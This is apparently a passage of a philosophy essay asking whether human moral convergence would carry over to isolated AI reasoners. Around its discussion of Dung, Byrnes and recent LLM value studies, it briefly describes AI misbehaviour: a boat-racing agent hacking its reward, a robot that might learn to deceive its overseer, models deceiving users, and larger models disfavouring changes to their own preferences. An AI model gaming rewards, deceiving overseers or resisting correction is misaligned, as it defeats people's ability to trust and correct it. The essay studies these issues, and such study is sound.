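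Even earlier, in AD 9, the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves and criticised the trade on moral grounds, but he withdrew the ban three years later. On a generous count, then, opposition to slavery arose separately three or four times, and only the Atlantic case led to abolition across the world. These cases suggest that people in very different cultures can see that something is wrong with slavery, but that this has seldom been enough to end it.

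### Agreement by negotiation

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights looks like a more general case of convergence. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Hopster uses it as his most dramatic example of countries influencing each other, because governments deliberated and bargained over it after a war that had shocked them all.

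Negotiators can reach agreement by giving each other good reasons or by leaving out whatever divides them. Both happened in the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Hansa Mehta, the Indian delegate to the drafting commission, objected that "all men" might leave out women, and the final text refers to "all human beings". The drafters also avoided saying whether rights come from God or from nature. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a related UNESCO inquiry, reported that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

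Most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule, so their inhabitants had no say in the vote. Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because the text included a right to change one's religion. So did South Africa, whose government began to introduce apartheid that year. The Declaration was not legally binding, which made it easier to support. Its adoption shows that governments could agree on a common standard, but not that they had reached it by the same reasoning or intended to follow it.

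### Moral truth and the power of reasoning

The liberal trend does little to settle whether moral realism is true. Huemer's theory predicts something like it, but we would also expect it from self-interest, imitation and pressure from powerful states, all of which we know were at work. The trend is therefore about as likely if realism is false as if it is true. This doesn't weaken arguments for realism that never relied on the trend, since people could be discovering moral truths while also protecting their own interests.

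Reasoning alone did not produce abolition, since arguments against slavery were available for about 1,400 years before a movement succeeded. Yet abolition is hard to explain without those arguments. The Royal Navy had protected the British slave trade before 1807, and the trade was still profitable when Britain abolished it that year, but many people in Britain had changed their minds about it. Moral realists and antirealists can both accept this account, because it concerns what moved people and not whether they were right.

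It is less clear why the arguments took so long to work. They may have been too weak to move anyone who did not already sympathise with slaves, or people may have resisted strong arguments because they profited from slavery. A mind with no stake in slavery would not have that reason to resist, but weak arguments would still fail to move it unless it already sympathised with slaves. The owners' profits were certainly an obstacle, but they cannot have been the only one, because most free people in the Roman Empire owned no slaves and still built no movement against slavery.

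## What carries over to an artificial reasoner outside human society

The people who turned against Britain's slave trade had arguments, but they also had sympathies, neighbours, preachers, newspapers and a Parliament. An isolated artificial reasoner would have no neighbours, and whether it had anything else on that list would depend on how people built it.

No existing AI is fully isolated from human society. Developers choose what a system learns from and reward some of its answers, so people influence it even if it has no peers. Full isolation is still worth considering because an AI might one day run for years without correction, or become so powerful that it gains nothing from anyone's approval.

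### The causes one at a time

| Cause of human convergence | Would an isolated reasoner have it? | How people could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved dispositions | No | Make something like sympathy rewarding to it, or have it imitate people |
| Shared cooperation problems | Only if it depends on other agents | Keep it dependent on partners who can refuse to help |
| Argument and reflection | Yes, if it can examine its own goals | No need, though it must have some values to reason from |
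| Conformity | No | Show it what others think, or run many copies together |
| Cultural transmission | No | Train it on human writing |
| Institutions and force | No | Reward approved answers, restrict it or threaten to shut it down |

Like natural selection, training keeps whatever scores well. But a system trained to predict protein shapes never had helpless young to feed or cheating neighbours to punish, so nothing in its history favoured sympathy or resentment.

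Whether a machine faced cooperation problems would depend on its circumstances. A machine that relies on people for electricity has the same selfish reason to cooperate as the neighbours in the harvest example, but it will need another reason once it runs its own power stations.

Only the normative kind of conformity requires company. People in Kelly's online experiments moved towards the opinion of 58 strangers they would never meet. A machine could likewise treat human opinion as evidence about right and wrong. But if it understood how people come to agree, it might give a billion people who learned the same view at school only as much weight as a handful of independent judges.

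Real systems differ most from an isolated reasoner in what people have taught them. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, which contains more moral opinion than any child hears. Developers then train it further by rewarding the answers they prefer. This second stage resembles China's textbook reform, since one authority chooses the lesson and every copy of the model learns it.

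Argument is the only cause of human moral convergence that a capable reasoner would have without anyone supplying it. Argument alone would give a machine our values only if the machine reached our moral conclusions and then acted on them.

### Whether knowing what is right changes a goal

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine could reach the right moral conclusions and not act on them. He grants that a superintelligence might answer moral questions and write ethics papers better than anyone. The orthogonality thesis allows this because it concerns an agent's goals rather than what the agent can work out.

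Suppose a machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, and it correctly concludes that it ought to stop. To act on that conclusion it needs a motive, and all its motives come from that goal. Changing the goal would result in fewer paperclips, so by the machine's own standard the change would be a mistake. Dung compares the machine to someone who wants his football team to win. That desire gives him no reason to start wanting something else, since he might then end up playing for the other side.

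Peter Railton, another philosopher, suspects that intelligence and morality are harder to separate. He thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, it might be impossible to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies that this argument still concerns abilities rather than goals, and that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, Railton would have to show that a machine can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals.

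An obvious objection to Dung is that people do change their final goals. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. If so, abolitionists never changed their final goals and only found that slavery conflicted with something they already wanted, which means human moral convergence gives no precedent for a machine that changes its final goals. But people have starved themselves for a cause, which suggests that the drive for food isn't final in the sense Dung needs. He also answers, more convincingly, that people and machines are very different, so reasoning might be able to change our final goals but not a machine's.

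The mathematician Olle Häggström described another route from realism to moral machines, which relies on internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. If moral facts exist, if a superintelligence can discover them, and if internalism is true, the superintelligence will be motivated to act morally. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 65 per cent of specialists in the field favoured realism and 41 per cent favoured internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, in which case the share would be lower.

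Dung's main objection is that internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement, not what moral judgements cause. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow any of it. Strict internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she calls something wrong. They would have to say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, and this would not make the machine any less dangerous.

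Dung also draws on how developers train many AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn the most reward. Developers can choose almost any reward. One program, trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, became very good at circling endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. Dung admits that nobody knows whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and that the argument may not cover systems trained in other ways.

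### Whether reason leads to the same place

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong considers what would have to be true if every superintelligent machine that people built were bound to end up with one of a few goals. A dictator might want a machine that will cover the country in statues of him, and his engineers, knowing that clever machines tend to become moral, might do everything they can to prevent that. They would have to fail every time, as would everyone else who wanted a machine with a goal outside those few.

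Suppose too that someone built an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. The dictator could connect it to a much simpler machine that wanted statues. The simpler machine would ask the oracle which plan produced the most statues and then carry it out, so together they would be a superintelligent statue builder. Armstrong also asks why design mistakes should make machines' goals more alike. One might expect mistakes to make those goals more varied.

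This is a strong case against the claim that all intelligent machines must share our values, but such machines could still tend to share them. A determined government could probably build a brilliant machine that rejected the theory of evolution, yet most people who study biology come to accept it.

Some moral realists think that reasoning draws all minds, including artificial ones, towards moral truth. They argue that a superintelligence would have to know a great deal of mathematics, which nobody learns by observing numbers. If it can discover truths of that kind, it should also discover that suffering is bad. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. On this view, he would care if he were fully rational, because he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how pain feels. Similarly, a rational machine would see that paperclips aren't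 worth making for their own sake and would stop wanting them. Humans can criticise the desires evolution gave them, even though it shaped them to reproduce rather than to do philosophy, and a machine might do the same with the goals its training gave it.

These realists reject Dung's assumption that a motive has to come from an existing goal. They think a rational agent can come to want something simply by seeing that it is worth wanting.

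Others who share Parfit's realism reply that this argument confuses two kinds of rationality. An agent is procedurally rational if it weighs evidence, avoids contradictions and chooses suitable means to its ends, and substantively rational if it cares about what is worth caring about. Parfit's man makes no mistake of fact or logic, so he can be perfectly rational in the procedural sense and still have a ridiculous preference. Anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine will be substantively rational has assumed the argument's conclusion.

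One of these critics compares the possible sets of beliefs to a huge spider's web with many centres, each a fully coherent outlook. Reasoning moves a thinker along the strands to a nearby centre, but nothing shows which centre is true. Ten logically independent basic moral questions with two possible answers each would allow 1,024 consistent outlooks. So reflection could remove the contradictions from a machine's outlook without bringing it closer to ours.

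In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, a realist who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, estimates a chance of perhaps 60 per cent that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. But he allows that reflection may only make views more coherent, in which case a thinker who starts with mistaken views may keep them. He also wonders whether a machine that couldn't feel pain could see why pain is bad. He suggests that it might learn human intuitions from human writing, or that people might build conscious machines to do the moral reasoning.

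Both remedies give the machine a starting point that reasoning alone might not provide. They might well work, but the case for moral machines would then depend on how people built the machines. Neither remedy gives a reason to expect that a machine without human intuitions or feelings would come to share our values.

### Approval as a human motive

People sometimes change what they want after hearing an argument, but Dung's paperclip machine has no motive to do so. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, thinks a built-in human drive he calls "approval reward" explains much of the difference.

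On Byrnes's account, the brain rewards us for some things, such as eating when hungry, and punishes us for others, such as touching a hot stove. Part of this system responds to how other people feel about us. We feel good when a friend or someone we admire is pleased with what we're doing, and bad when they're displeased. We feel the same, more weakly, when we only imagine their reaction. He thinks most people imagine such reactions thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that this produces pride, much norm-following and the wish to be a certain kind of person.

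He uses it to explain why people, unlike the paperclip machine, don't mind their values changing. A person cares whether her friends and heroes would admire what she wants. If they would think well of someone who grew more generous with age, she can look forward to that change in herself, even though she would rather keep her money now.

Developers can't produce the approval reward drive just by rewarding good behaviour. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it following the rules, and perhaps to deceive her. It would take no pride in obeying when she was out of the room. Language models show some signs of approval reward because they imitate people who have it, but Byrnes doesn't know whether those signs would survive in much more capable models. He expects the most powerful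 future AIs to be a different kind of system that would lack the drive unless programmers added it, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

The theory is speculative. Byrnes attributes the drive to groups of brain cells that neuroscientists have not yet identified. Readers have also objected that he applies the idea too broadly, using it even to explain why people save up for a car. The theory is also better at explaining why people follow norms than why they first began to punish those who broke them.

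If Byrnes is even partly right, reasoning is harder to separate from social pressure than it seemed, because people imagine an audience even when they are alone. Bentham, for example, may have written his unpublished essay for the enlightened readers he hoped would exist one day. Solitary human reflection is therefore an imperfect guide to what an isolated machine would do.

Giving a machine approval reward would not by itself make it good. A planter's son who longed for the respect of other planters would have learned to defend slavery. The drive makes people responsive to moral argument when they admire those who follow good arguments, so a machine with the drive would also need to admire such people.

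### What isolation could free a reasoner to do

Social pressure has also kept people from following good arguments. Bentham had reason to fear what would happen if he published. Thousands of others must have had doubts about slavery that they never voiced because their customers, congregations or parents-in-law owned slaves. A machine outside human society would not have these social ties or a financial stake in slavery.

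An artificial reasoner might take moral reasoning further than people do. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives the example of wild animals, which make up almost all the creatures that can suffer. Most people have never considered whether these animals' suffering matters, and few have concluded that it doesn't. He suspects that most wouldn't care much even if a superintelligent AI told them it was important. A reasoner with no habits to defend could at least take the question seriously, if it cared about suffering.

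The disadvantage of isolation is that the reasoner has no other people to stop it from following bad arguments. Suppose each step of a moral argument has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, independently of the others. A ten-step argument then has only about a 60 per cent chance of being sound throughout. If a woman reaches a shocking conclusion by such an argument, her friends will probably tell her that she has gone wrong somewhere, and about four times in ten they will be right. An isolated reasoner could set a copy of itself to look for mistakes, which would address part of Mercier and Sperber's worry about solitary thinkers, but the copy would have the same blind spots.

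### Whether more capable models have more similar values

Language models are the only artificial reasoners that researchers can question about morality in large numbers, though the models are not isolated from human society. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used these choices to work out how highly each model ranked each outcome. The better two models did on a broad test of knowledge, the more similar their rankings tended to be.

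Some of the values that Mazeika and colleagues found in AI models are hard to see as moral discoveries. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers suspect that the models grew more alike because they had learned from much the same text. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences. Dung would expect this of agents that protect their goals, though the researchers did not find models actively resisting such changes.

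*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how 21 models from six companies and a representative sample of Americans rated the wrongness of behaviour in 116 brief scenes, such as a boy laughing at an amputee or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The models ranked the types of wrong in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they were harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. For nearly every company, the more capable models were further from the human ratings. Models from the same company also resembled each other.

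The models therefore differed from the public in the same direction as the liberal shift. As Kirgis points out, the grouping by company suggests that developers' training has a lot to do with this, although his study can't identify the cause. For instance, developers deliberately train models to be honest, and honesty often conflicts with loyalty. So the difference may not support the view that reason favours liberal values.

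*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers with people's on another test, the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. Larger models came closer to the human answers, but slowly. At the reported rate, a model ten times larger would be only about a fifth closer. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones. The larger models varied less among themselves, which could mean that they were approaching a shared set of values or only that each had become more consistent.

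*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) studied models that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained in how to behave. Its method looks for the set of moral verdicts that the model itself finds most coherent, without telling it which verdicts people consider right. This brought out moral judgements that the models already had, most successfully on justice and common-sense morality. The researchers take this as a sign of latent moral reasoning. It also fits with the models having absorbed human opinions from their training text, since making those opinions more coherent should lead somewhere near other human opinions.

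The language of a dilemma can also change a model's verdict. According to *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models were more likely to permit an act when a dilemma's wording stressed care and fairness, and less likely when it stressed loyalty, authority or purity. This held in English, Russian and Chinese, but the pattern differed in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. Translation should not affect models that follow only the arguments. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training mostly on English text can tilt models towards Western values, and that models sometimes adjust their moral justifications to fit the apparent identity of the person asking.

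Researchers who work closely with AI models disagree about what the models have learned. In *Dialogue*, a debate from 2026, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that leading models have grasped what it means to be good, and no longer merely mirror human values. He thinks goodness is a natural concept that learners discover as they make their ideas more coherent. He also admits that models often deceive their users, and that conversations with models helped to restore his confidence in the idea. His opponent replies that the models give contradictory answers about which policies are good, depending on how people phrase the question. Models could contradict themselves and still have an imperfect grasp of goodness, but so far the evidence that they grasp it comes more from impressions than from experiments.

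### Models in groups

Models also influence each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each round, they paired copies at random and asked each to pick a letter from a list of ten, with a reward if both picked the same one. Each copy could see only its own last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. Most groups settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Once a group had settled, a large enough minority that always picked a different letter could make the other copies switch.

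The groups were settling on letters rather than moral views, but one finding matters for any attempt to infer shared reasons from agreement. Separate groups of the same model tended to settle on the same few letters, even when single copies had initially shown no preference. The preference came from how the copies responded to their early successes and failures. Separate groups of one model can therefore agree because they share a quirk, which makes their agreement less informative than agreement between Macy's separate worlds would have been.

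Discussion also shifted models' moral judgements in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025). Six models rated how acceptable various harmful acts were, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion among two or three copies of the same model. When the act meant harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, discussion raised the odds of a more accepting answer by about 80 per cent. It made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as in diverting a trolley. All six models shifted, though GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three.

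Human groups move in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, people in groups give more weight to consequences, while some of the models gave less weight to moral rules and others became more impartial between strangers and friends. The study can't show whether the copies persuaded each other or just went along, because the researchers had told them to work towards a shared judgement. Either way, the similarity between people's answers and the models' was not a sign of shared reasoning.

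### Why these are poor tests of independent convergence

None of these models reached its moral views independently of people or of the other models. They learned from overlapping collections of human writing, in which abolitionists have already won the argument and few people defend slavery. That writing contains good arguments, but it also reflects the effects of fear, fashion, schooling and conquest on human opinion. Companies then train their models to meet similar standards, and some train them partly on the output of other models. If a hundred models condemn slavery, their agreement is an extreme case of Galton's problem. Kohli's models were far from independent even on a task unrelated to morals, and there is no reason to expect more independence on moral questions.

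### A better experiment

Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman that would remove some of this dependence. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example with more trust in intuition or a stronger preference for simple theories. They would find out which AIs did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if very different approaches led to similar answers, this would be evidence that they were tracking the truth. But AIs trained on the same human books would still share their starting points.

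A better test of the argument from human convergence would also vary the starting points. Researchers could train agents in simulated worlds with simple creatures that the agents could help or harm. The agents would learn from mathematics, science and records of those worlds, but not from human moral writing. Filtering moral judgments out of ordinary text would be very hard because words such as "cruel" and "theft" express them. The agents might therefore have to learn an artificial language.

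The researchers would train eight agents for each of 20 unrelated goals, such as stacking blocks or mapping caves, for a total of 160. Each of the eight would have a different combination of three features, from none to all: a reward for other creatures' wellbeing, partners whose help it needed, and something like approval reward. The researchers should use several designs to reduce the risk of shared quirks. Once training stopped, each agent would spend a long time alone with the same facts and arguments, some of them deliberately unsound, and would be free to change its goals.

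Afterwards the researchers would ask each agent for its moral judgements and, separately, observe what it did when acting on them was costly. The main theories predict different results:

| If this is right | Moral judgements after reflection | Goals after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Singer: reason leads to equal concern for all | Similar in all the agents | Similar in all the agents |
| Street: values depend on what shaped them | Similar only in agents that began with similar values | Similar only in agents that began with similar values |
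| Dung: knowledge doesn't supply a motive | Possibly similar in all the agents | Mostly unchanged |
| Byrnes: approval makes people open to change | Possibly similar in all the agents | More likely to change in agents with approval reward |

The agents should also answer some questions that have no right answer, such as which of ten symbols is best. If they agreed as closely about symbols as about harming the creatures, the agreement about harm would mean very little.

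The hardest part would be getting agents to examine their goals at all. If the researchers rewarded an agent for revising its goals well, they would have to decide what a good revision was, and might teach it their own values by accident. They could instead reward it only for finding mistakes in mathematics and science, and see whether it then questioned its goals without prompting. We would learn little about a superintelligence from an agent too simple to do this, and more from a very capable agent with no human values, but that agent could be dangerous to build.

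Researchers could try a more modest version with human texts. They could train one model only on Chinese writing, another only on Arabic and a third only on Latin, all from before 1500, and prompt each to reason at length about whether slavery is acceptable. The models would still pick up human sympathies from the texts, so the experiment could not show what a mind without them would conclude. The Arabic and Latin writers had also read some of the same Greek philosophers, and the surviving texts may be too few to train a capable model. But if all three models' answers shifted from accepting slavery towards rejecting it, without any contact with each other or with modern opinion, argument would be a much better explanation than conformity or force.
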